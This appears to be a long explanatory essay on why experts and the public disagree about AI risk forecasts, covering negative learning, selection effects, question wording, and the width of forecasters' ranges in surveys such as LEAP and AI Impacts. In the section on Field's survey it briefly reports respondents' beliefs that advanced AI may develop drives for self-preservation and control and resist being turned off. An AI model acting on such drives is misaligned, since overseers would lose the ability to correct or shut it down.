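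People with middling knowledge may be the most overconfident in the general population too. Nautilus' *A little bit of science knowledge is a dangerous thing* describes an analysis of four large surveys of scientific knowledge in Europe and the United States, covering 30 years. It found the most overconfidence among people with a fair amount of knowledge, rather than those with the least. But when political scientists surveyed a large and varied group of students at the start and end of an introductory course, the students' confidence and knowledge had moved closer together. So teaching doesn't always make people overconfident, and the way people learn probably matters.

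None of these studies concerned long-range forecasts. The people diagnosing zombie diseases could correct their theories because each case had a known answer. Someone who has spent a few weeks reading about AI and extinction has no known answers to check against, so their overconfidence could last for years, even after they become an expert. If so, experts who give wide ranges might be better calibrated than those who give narrow ones.

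### Learning the wrong thing

Specialists with plenty of data can also go wrong. Climate researchers use the term *negative learning* for cases where new technical information moves scientific beliefs away from what later proves correct. Their best example is the damage chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. These chemicals were once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

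In 1976 the US National Research Council estimated that these chemicals would eventually destroy 7.5% of the ozone. A few years later it raised the estimate to 16.5% (Jacobs, *New assessments of ozone depletion*, 1980), while a British government report called such estimates of doubtful significance because scientists understood so little. By 1984 the widely accepted figure was only 2% to 4% (Los Angeles Times, *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone*, 1986). The forecasts depended on at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 reactions driven by light. Chemists had been measuring the speeds of these reactions more accurately, and most of the new measurements happened to lower the estimate.

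Then, in 1985, scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In places, ozone was as much as 45% below its 1960s level. F. Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists who had first warned about chlorofluorocarbons, pointed out that none of the models in use showed this. The models generally left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, because chemists had assumed these were too slow to matter. More accurate measurements of the other reactions couldn't correct that mistake. Crutzen and Oppenheimer (2008), in *Learning about ozone depletion*, conclude that scientific learning can mislead policy makers, particularly when researchers combine few observations with a simplified model of a complex system.

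Forecasts varied much more after this. By early 1986, a draft NASA report projected a global loss of 4.9% to 9.4% over the next century, and a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report projected losses of up to 60% by the middle of it. Much of the difference arose because NASA held emissions at their 1980 level, while the EPA's highest figure was based on growth of 4.5% a year. The 45% figure also isn't directly comparable with the global estimates, because it describes one region in one season. Still, experts had good reason to be less sure in 1986 than in 1984.

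A simulation shows how careful updating can produce the same kind of error. In 2008, climate researchers used DICE, a model of the climate and the economy, to generate future temperatures. A simulated observer then used these temperatures to estimate *climate sensitivity*, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. The simulated world included a feedback that increased this warming by 40%, but the observer's model left it out.

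The observer updated by Bayes' rule after each decade from 2000 to 2040, and the range of estimates narrowed. But when the true sensitivity was 1.5, 3 or 5 degrees, the range narrowed around a value that was too high, because the observer mistook the effect of the missing feedback for higher sensitivity. Despite overestimating sensitivity, the observer underestimated later temperatures. When the true sensitivity was 3 degrees, a 100-year forecast made in 2080 had a larger error than one made in 2000.

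So negative learning can narrow a range that should stay wide, and the range widens only when someone discovers what the model left out. An AI researcher could make a similar mistake by measuring the trend in benchmark scores more and more precisely while leaving out, say, how AI systems help build their successors. Specialists who know this history might reasonably widen their ranges in advance to allow for mistakes in the model itself.

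The frequency of negative learning is harder to estimate, because researchers picked the examples after the forecasts had failed. In one of the worst examples, nuclear power, even the US Atomic Energy Commission's most conservative outlook in the mid-1970s put American capacity in 2000 at more than eight times the actual figure. But demographers' forecasts of the world's population in 2000 were reasonably accurate from the late 1950s on. Forecasts of energy use a decade ahead have also done fairly well in periods of gradual change, though many AI experts don't expect gradual change in AI.

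### A passing stage or a lasting state

Much of this is compatible with expertise eventually narrowing uncertainty. In the private-signals model, disagreement falls once people have enough evidence. The people diagnosing zombie diseases stopped growing more confident for a while, which let their accuracy start to catch up. Chemists eventually added the missing reactions to their ozone models. Widening may be a stage that people and fields go through before they reach agreement.

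But this stage could last a very long time. If disagreement peaks after 100 signals and experts get one useful signal a year, it will keep growing for a century. Anyone setting AI policy before then would have to deal with the disagreement as if it were permanent. And if people interpret the evidence differently, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the disagreement may actually be permanent.

One comparison between experts and the public can't distinguish a stage from a lasting state. If the experts disagree more, they may be on their way to the peak, or they may have settled into different readings of the same evidence. Several kinds of data would help:

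- **Forecasts from the same people over several years.** In a passing stage, disagreement should rise and then fall while each person's range keeps narrowing. If disagreement is permanent, it should level off well above zero however much evidence arrives. The repeated questions that LEAP plans could show this, but forecasts for a fixed date usually get easier as the date approaches. Researchers would therefore also need questions that always look, say, five years ahead.
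- **Forecasts from people with at least three levels of knowledge.** With only beginners and experts, a rise followed by a fall can look like a steady rise, a steady fall or no change at all.
- **Forecasts before and after people share their private evidence.** If private evidence causes the disagreement, most of it should disappear. If people interpret the evidence differently, most of it should remain.
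- **Predictions about the evidence itself.** Researchers could ask forecasters how likely a particular test result would be if AI were dangerous, and how likely if it were not. People who give very different answers shouldn't expect the result to bring them together.

Several years of convergence wouldn't prove that disagreement was ending. Acemoglu and colleagues found that two people's beliefs can stay very close for a long time while they learn the broad features of the evidence, then move apart as finer details begin to matter.

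## The view that selection and question wording set the spread

On a third view, differences between groups of forecasters have little to do with how much their members know. People who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, so specialists may have been more worried than other people before they began studying the subject. How researchers ask a question can also change the answers, sometimes by more than the gap between any two groups. If this view is right, comparing experts with laypeople reveals little about how expertise affects uncertainty.

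### How selection can move a whole group

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers each make a rough guess at the risk that AI will cause human extinction, and the median guess is 1%. Suppose also that each researcher's chance of moving into AI safety work equals their guess, so someone who says 50% has a 50% chance of moving.

| Estimate of the risk | Researchers | Expected number who enter safety work |
|---|---|---|
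| 1% | 550 | 5.5 |
| 5% | 250 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 73 |

The median estimate is 20% among the 73 researchers who enter safety work and still 1% among those who don't. A survey would show a twentyfold gap between specialists and other researchers, even though nobody has learned anything.

Selection also changes how much the specialists disagree with each other. The middle half of the original 1,000 estimates runs from 1% to 5%, and that of the safety workers' estimates from 20% to 50%. The range is wider, at 30 percentage points instead of 4, but the ratio between its ends is smaller, at 2.5 instead of 5. So a survey could find that specialists disagree more than their colleagues in percentage points but less as a ratio, even if nobody has changed their mind.

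When people enter in proportion to their estimates, the group's mean rises by the variance of the original estimates divided by their mean. In the example, the mean is 0.073 and the variance is about 0.0139, so the mean rises by about 0.19, from 7% to 26%. If everyone had agreed at the start, the variance would have been zero and selection would have changed nothing. Selection can only sort people who already disagree, so their original disagreement must have other causes, such as the differences in worldview that researchers later found in an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find what would change their minds.

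Selection can also lower a group's estimates. People who think AI is probably safe may be more willing to spend a career building it. Surveys add a second selection effect, because some people are more likely than others to answer questions about the end of humanity.

### Two clusters of belief

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind such gaps. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and about 9% (ten people) were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge to which Field also belonged. The comparison between occupations probably includes only seven of the safety researchers, because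 their average ratings all match whole numbers divided by seven.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. People who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated and humans can always turn off a system that behaves badly. Other respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls these two clusters "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

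The clusters are correlations between statements, and they don't show that experts fall into two separate camps. For example, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have agreed with both.

Field also asked how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety:

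| Idea | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Controlling and evaluating systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
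| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Since 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more.

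Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some other differences look larger. For example, 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight agreed that humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than rejecting its premises.

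### Learning or selection?

A correlation between familiarity and concern can't show which came first. Suppose that 40 out of 100 researchers have read the safety literature, and that 24 of them are worried about AI, compared with 12 of the 60 who haven't read it. This could happen if 20% of both groups were worried at the start and reading convinced another 16 people. It could also happen if reading convinced nobody, but the same 36 people were worried from the start and two-thirds of them chose to read the literature, compared with a quarter of the unworried. A survey taken afterwards would give the same results in both cases.

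The few safety researchers in Field's sample could have produced most of the correlation. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and holding that belief. Suppose being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, which is plausible but only a guess. Multiplying the two gives a correlation of −0.2 between familiarity and the belief, close to the reported −0.23, even if familiarity makes no difference among everyone else.

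An experiment can better separate learning from selection because respondents don't choose what they read. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts and compared their beliefs before and after. Three were warnings about technology by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect of the readings. This is weak evidence against learning, because only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 per text, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also very different from years of study.

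*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, which asked people how much they had thought about the subject. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. The median probability respondents gave for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

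AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, published in October 2025, breaks down the answers by how much researchers had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group, while those who had thought about them "a lot" or "a great deal" gave similar or somewhat higher figures. If learning about AI risk greatly increased concern, or if concern were the main reason people thought about it, the second group should have been much more worried. The small difference therefore counts against a large effect of either kind among ordinary AI researchers, though it provides little evidence about the few who make safety their career.

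The breakdown also helps answer critics of the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers thought the survey's questions and funding had biased its results towards alarm. But the invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had barely considered the subject probably didn't take part because they were worried about it, so AI safety enthusiasts are unlikely to be the cause of the 5% median. AI Impacts ran another edition in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon" in the same FAQ, but its blog still listed none in May 2026.

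The strongest selection appears among people who go out of their way to hear about AI risk. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the talk. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the risk was 50%, compared with the AI researchers' 5% on a similar question. Some of the gap may come from the wording, since the Harvard survey asked people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

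Before the talk, people who already knew a lot about the arguments did not give significantly higher estimates than people who knew little. This is consistent with people having come because they were worried. Those who know little about AI risk may attend such a talk only if it already frightens them, so familiarity may still affect estimates in other groups.

After the talk, 60% of the 15 people who had known a little about the arguments raised their estimate, and nobody lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered it. By the end, people with less prior knowledge gave higher estimates, the opposite of the pattern in Field's survey. This correlation between familiarity and concern didn't exist before they spent an hour with one persuasive speaker. Social pressure may explain part of the change, and nobody checked whether it lasted.

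To separate learning from selection properly, researchers would need to record people's estimates before they chose a career, then follow both those who entered safety work and those who didn't. In the example of 1,000 researchers, such a study would show that the future safety workers already had a median estimate of 20% before they chose that work.

### When the wording moves the answer

AI Impacts tests the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question. The largest effect in the 2023 survey concerned when machines will be able to do everything people do. Some researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the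 second by 2116.

The 69-year gap is odd, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, and the wording may not be the only cause. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered several particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and had tried to think of one of the last jobs machines would take over.

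A second test changed only the way people gave their forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines mastering every task. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. AI Impacts combines the two in its published forecasts, so some of the apparent disagreement between researchers comes from the format. If half of a group centres on 17 years and half on 34, the format alone gives their central forecasts a standard deviation of 8.5 years.

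Answers to the extinction questions were more consistent, but the medians still conflicted. Researchers gave a median probability of 5% when asked about AI advances causing extinction or a similar loss of power, and 10% when asked about this happening because humans couldn't control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

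### Percentages and odds

The most extreme effect comes from a survey that the XPT's organisers ran among college graduates. When these members of the public answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed people from the same sample examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are drops of 750,000-fold and 600,000-fold.

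The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed to the lower answers. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a 5% chance as smaller than a 1 in 20 chance, so they may give a lower number in the second format to express the same feeling of unlikeliness. The lightning example may also have made 1 in 20 seem absurdly high for the end of humanity. Neither answer clearly reflects what people believed, and many may not have had a definite probability in mind.

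The test didn't include experts or superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities. AI Impacts gives two reasons to doubt that its own survey has the same problem. The first is that researchers who believed the risk was tiny would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. This isn't convincing, because members of the public also gave a median of 5% before they switched to 1 in 15 million. The second is that people who had thought a lot about AI gave slightly higher estimates than everyone else, even though they have probably come across other examples of low-probability events. This is better evidence, but it doesn't show what those people would say if they had to answer in odds.

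The answer format can also change how much people seem to disagree. Suppose one person thinks the chance of extinction is about 1 in 1,000 and another thinks it is about 1 in a million. Both would answer 0% if they rounded to the nearest whole percentage, but their answers would differ by a factor of about 1,000 if the survey asked for odds.

Wording can't be the whole explanation for disagreement, because participants in the XPT who answered identical questions still gave widely different estimates.

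### Asking what other experts will say

LEAP's first survey shows how a question can change the apparent spread even when every respondent understands it. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress. The survey's report originally presented this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would be the best match.

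Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be much higher than 55%. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the difference. Suppose a forecaster sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. The forecaster expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The expected share is then

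0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so the forecaster does best by answering 36%, although their probability of rapid progress is only 23%.

The same arithmetic makes forecasters look closer together than they are. With those error rates, someone who sees a 5% chance of rapid progress should answer about 24%, and someone who sees a 60% chance should answer 62%, so a 55-point disagreement about AI becomes a 38-point difference in the survey. Two people who agree about AI can also give different answers if one trusts the panel less.

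It is unclear how many panelists reasoned like this. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the original description was accidentally right for those people, but nobody can tell who they were.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the text but defended the question. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and the panel's vote gives the organisers a result to score. Ezra Karger also argued that a stubborn expert who will always see rapid progress can still give useful information by predicting what other experts will say. titotal accepted that some questions need to be scoreable, but suggested first asking people for their own probabilities, then separately asking them to predict the panel's vote. That would measure disagreement better,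 because it would separate people's opinions about AI from their opinions about the panel.

Bouchard also worried that the choice of scenarios could lead panelists to expect more progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, which Bouchard thought was too much for the lowest option. One of the survey's designers replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. LEAP would have to try a different set of scenarios to find out how much the choice mattered.

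### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

If selection and wording can change risk estimates this much, governments might do better to ignore them, as the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar accidents, but no past cases are similar enough to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory predicts what AI will do to society. The third way is personal judgment, which they think is too weak a basis for costly restrictions.

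A good forecasting record doesn't solve this problem, because ordinary scoring rules barely penalize errors about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to many events whose true probability is one in a million. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for an error is its square, so overestimating by a factor of 10,000 adds only 0.0001 per question. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 100 times as much. Someone could have an excellent record and still be very bad at estimating the risk of extinction.

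Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, disagrees in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman argues that stating beliefs as probabilities is useful even for rare and distant events, because it lets other people check who has been right about AI progress and can complement tools such as scenario planning. People can check forecasts this way on questions that resolve within a few years, but not on extinction.

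A stronger reply is that governments can't avoid guessing. As AI Impacts points out, a decision to hurry a technology along or to regulate it carefully depends on guesses about its benefits and harms. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost 1% as much as the catastrophe. The measure is worth having if the risk is above 2%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower, even if it never states a number.

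Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. This works well for measures that are cheap or have other benefits, such as better cybersecurity, because people who put the risk at 0.01% and at 10% can both support them. But expensive measures are worthwhile only if the risk is high enough, so governments need at least a rough estimate to decide on them, and they should get it by asking the question in more than one way. If experts' median estimate is 5% when they answer in percentages but 1 in 10,000 when they answer in odds, the measure in the example is worthwhile at the first figure but not at the second, and a larger survey in either format won't settle which figure to use.

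## Do better-informed people give wider ranges?

AI experts should give narrower ranges than the public if expertise narrows uncertainty, and wider ones if it teaches people how many things could make a forecast wrong. LEAP helps test this because experts, superforecasters and the public answer the same questions, and its scoring rewards ranges that match a person's actual uncertainty.

Across the questions in LEAP's first three surveys that allowed a range, Murphy and colleagues found that within-person uncertainty made up 49% of the total variance in experts' forecasts and 37% in the public's. These percentages are shares of different totals, so they don't establish that experts are less sure of themselves. If the public's total variance were about a third larger than the experts', within-person uncertainty would be about the same in both groups, and the typical range would be equally wide.

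### From three numbers to a variance

The shares also depend on the beta distribution that Murphy and colleagues fit to each person's three answers. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three answers exactly, and its tails are guesswork.

Suppose someone answers the robotaxi question with 8%, 20% and 35%, and thinks all values between neighbouring answers are equally likely. If they spread the top quarter of their probability evenly between 35% and 50%, their standard deviation is about 15 points. Spreading that quarter evenly between 35% and 100% instead raises the standard deviation to about 26 points and triples the variance. LEAP would fit the same curve in both cases because it would receive the same three answers.

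Three answers may also fail to show that a person is torn between two opposing views. One LEAP expert was torn between thinking that AI is overhyped and thinking that people cling to a false belief that human intelligence is unique. Such a person might expect either a very low number or a very high one, and a smooth curve could put too much probability in between.

These problems affect every group, so the difference between 49% and 37% is probably more reliable than either figure, but we can't tell from it whose ranges are wider.

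### Driverless taxis in 2030

The robotaxi question gives a more direct comparison. The table shows the median answer in each group for each percentile.

| Group | 25th percentile | Central forecast | 75th percentile | Width in points | Ratio of upper end to lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8% | 20% | 35% | 27 | 4.4 |
| Superforecasters | 4% | 8% | 20% | 16 | 5.0 |
| Public | 5% | 12% | 20% | 15 | 4.0 |

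In percentage points, the experts' range is almost twice as wide as the superforecasters' or the public's. Much of this difference may reflect the experts' higher forecasts, since someone who expects 20% has more room to be wrong by 10 points than someone who expects 8%. Using ratios partly corrects for this, and the superforecasters' range is then the widest. The public's range is the narrowest on both measures.

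Murphy and colleagues warn against reading such pairs of medians as a typical person's interval, but their other figures allow a rough check. The standard deviation within people equals the total standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the within-person share of the variance. The width of the middle half of the pooled distribution can stand in for the total standard deviation. That width is about 39 points for experts, 22 for superforecasters and 27 for the public, and the within-person shares are 53%, 52% and 34%. Multiplying each width by the square root of its share gives about 29, 16 and 16 points, almost the same pattern as in the table.

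Superforecasters and the public seem to give ranges that are equally wide in points, although the within-person share is 52% for superforecasters and 34% for the public. The public's share is lower because its members disagree more with each other.

Experts' ranges are wider mostly because their upper ends are higher. Their typical upper end is 15 points above the public's, while their typical lower end is only 3 points above. The pattern is similar in forecasts of AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040. The median expert sees a 25% chance that the share will exceed 43%, while the median member of the public sees the same chance that it will exceed 23%. Experts seem to take large effects more seriously without ruling out small ones.

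On the drug question, the two groups' central forecasts for 2030 don't differ significantly, so higher expert forecasts can't explain a difference in the width of their ranges. Experts tend to give lower 25th percentiles than the public, and their 75th percentiles are, if anything, slightly higher. This suggests that experts' ranges are wider on that question, in both points and ratios.

Measuring each person's range directly would be better. Murphy and colleagues say that in future work they will summarise the gaps between individuals' 25th and 75th percentiles.

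### Widths in economic forecasts

Another survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), reports enough data to estimate absolute widths for several questions. In it, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts of economic measures for 2030 and 2050. The paper reports the total standard deviation and the shares of variance within and between forecasters. Multiplying the total variance by the within-forecaster share and taking the square root gives an approximate standard deviation for individuals. In this table, "experts" combines the economists with the AI professionals.

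| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 (points) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| GDP growth, 2050 (points) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Labour force participation, 2030 (points) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Labour force participation, 2050 (points) | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Unemployment, 2030 (points) | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Unemployment, 2050 (points) | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2030 (points) | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
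| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2050 (points) | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Median household income, 2030 | $9,600 | $7,500 | $8,700 |
| Median household income, 2050 | $14,400 | $13,700 | $13,100 |

Experts have more within-person uncertainty than the public on seven of the ten forecasts, less on two and the same amount on one. Most of the differences are only about 10%. Superforecasters are a little surer than experts on nearly all ten forecasts. The ten results aren't independent, because the same people made all the forecasts. A few people with very wide ranges can also raise a group's figure. The calculation leaves out 22% to 42% of the public's forecasts, depending on the question, and generally fewer of the experts'. So the table is weak evidence that experts give wider ranges, but it counts against the idea that they give much narrower ones.

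For labour force participation in 2050, experts give wider individual ranges than the public, even though within-person uncertainty makes up a smaller share of their total variance (48%, compared with 59% for the public). Comparing these shares can therefore mislead about which group gives wider ranges.

The width of people's ranges may depend more on what they have learned than on how much. Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts in a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles for economic growth in 2030 were 1.0% and 4.0% overall, but 1.2% and 5.5% in the rapid scenario. The public's went from 1.0% and 3.9% to 2.0% and 6.0%. Both groups would therefore probably become less sure about growth if they learned that AI was about to advance rapidly. An expert who has come to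 expect rapid progress has good reason to give a wider range for the economy than one who has come to expect a plateau.

### Looking further ahead

Ranges should usually widen as the forecast date gets further away, and in LEAP they do, although the within-person share sometimes falls. When experts forecast the percentage of US work hours in which people will use generative AI, the total standard deviation rises from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030, while the within-person share falls from 65% to 53%. The share falls because disagreement between experts grows faster than their own uncertainty. The standard deviation of their central forecasts grows from about 3.4 to 15 points, while the standard deviation within people grows from about 4.6 to 16.

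The within-person share doesn't fall on every question. It is 53% for robotaxis in both 2027 and 2030. For AI-discovered drugs it is 41% in 2027 and 2030, and rises to 48% in 2040.

The experts' forecasts are less reassuring when their spread is measured as a ratio. The middle half of their pooled distribution for drug sales runs from 1.1% to 6.8% for 2027 and from 2.4% to 15.7% for 2030. The 2030 range is more than twice as wide in percentage points, but the upper end is about six times the lower end in both years. The within-person share doesn't change either, so individual ranges probably also grew roughly in line with people's central forecasts.

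The experts' ranges may have widened too little. If someone isn't sure whether a quantity will double or triple every year, their high forecast is 1.5 times their low one after one year and 7.6 times after five. Uncertainty about a growth rate should make the ratio between the high and low forecasts larger for later dates. Experts may have been so unsure about the current sales of AI-discovered drugs that even their forecasts for 2027 had to be wide. Or they may have put their usual margin around a best guess without thinking enough about the extra three years. The Denver weather forecasters made a similar mistake when they barely widened their ranges for the next day.

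### Narrower ranges that miss as often

The width of a range doesn't show whether the person was right to choose it. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) measured both the width and the accuracy of people's ranges, using questions with known answers. It compared 92 students at the University of California, San Diego with 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Everyone answered 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry, giving a range for each that they were 90% sure contained the answer. Each group was therefore expert on one subject and novice on the other, which helps separate the effect of knowledge from other differences between the groups, such as age.

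Half of the questions asked for percentages, such as the share of UCSD students who came from San Diego. On these, experts gave narrower ranges, with midpoints closer to the truth. The two effects almost cancelled out. Both groups had expected their ranges to contain the answer 90% of the time, but the experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

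The other half asked for quantities, such as IBM's revenue. Experts' midpoints were again closer to the truth, but their ranges were no narrower than students', so they contained the answer somewhat more often (43% against 36%). McKenzie and colleagues suspect this happened because students struggled to make their ranges wide enough for the IT industry's figures, which averaged over 27 billion.

On the percentage questions, experts were right to give narrower ranges than novices, but their ranges were still too narrow. If people's errors follow a bell curve, the experts' ranges, which contained the truth 44% of the time, would have to be about 2.8 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. The novices' ranges, which contained it 41% of the time, would have to be about 3 times as wide. After this correction, the experts' ranges would still be narrower. An expert's range is therefore more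 useful because it is closer to the truth, but an expert's claim to be 90% sure is no more reliable than a novice's.

People don't seem to expect this. When McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to another 136 students, the students predicted that experts' ranges would contain the answer about 75% of the time and novices' ranges 48% of the time. The prediction for novices was much closer to the actual result. The students were right that experts would give narrower ranges with midpoints closer to the truth. Someone who consults an expert for a trustworthy range may therefore get a narrower one instead.

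One explanation is that people want ranges to be informative as well as accurate. If a house sells for $525,000, many people would prefer an estimate of $480,000–$520,000 to one of $200,000–$800,000, although only the second contains the price. Yaniv and Foster, in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Feedback also encourages narrow ranges, because anyone can see immediately that a range is narrow, but it takes many outcomes to find out whether someone's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time.

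LEAP's experts don't show the same narrowing, perhaps because they are forecasting. A student who knows UCSD well can come close to a fact about its students, but nobody can know the robotaxi share for 2030 yet. In an earlier study of exchange-rate forecasts, which McKenzie and colleagues discuss, professionals made better point predictions than amateurs but gave equally wide ranges. Both groups' 90% ranges contained the rate only 40% to 56% of the time. In another study, graduate finance students were more overconfident about stock prices than undergraduates, although that study used a different kind of question.

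The surveys also differ in method. McKenzie and colleagues' participants gave 90% ranges with no reward for accuracy, while LEAP's participants mostly give ranges for the middle 50% and can win prizes. McKenzie and colleagues also discuss a study of auditors whose 50% and 80% ranges tended to be too wide and whose 98% ranges tended to be too narrow, although those auditors had received detailed training in giving probabilities. The 44% figure therefore can't be used to estimate by how much LEAP's ranges are too narrow.

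### Disagreement above the ceiling

The amount of disagreement between people is a partial check on LEAP's ranges before the outcomes are known. In the private-signals model, if people's ranges are as wide as their evidence justifies, disagreement always makes up less than half of the total variance. In LEAP, its share is 51% for experts and 63% for the public. On the robotaxi question, the share is 66% for the public, 47% for experts and 48% for superforecasters.

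The excess gives a minimum estimate of how much too narrow the public's ranges are, because a group's average squared error can't be smaller than the variance between its members' forecasts. If that variance is 63% of the total and the average stated variance is 37%, the stated variance would have to be at least 1.7 times as large to match the errors, and the typical standard deviation about 30% larger, even if the public's average forecast were exactly right. For experts, the same calculation gives only about 2%, which is too small to mean much.

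This fits the robotaxi and drug questions, where the public gave narrower ranges than experts. It also fits the research on beginners' overconfidence, though most members of the public haven't taken even a first course in AI. But carelessness could have the same effect, because someone who types numbers almost at random adds to disagreement without widening their own range. Murphy and colleagues removed participants who both rushed through the surveys and wrote very short explanations, but these made up only 2.5% of the public sample. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help distinguish the two explanations, because careless answers would probably change more than considered ones.

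The fitted curves are another weak point. If they made the public's variances 40% too small, correcting them would reduce disagreement to about half of the total. The tails are probably wrong by that much in the same direction for only a few people, but the example with three identical answers shows that such an error is possible.

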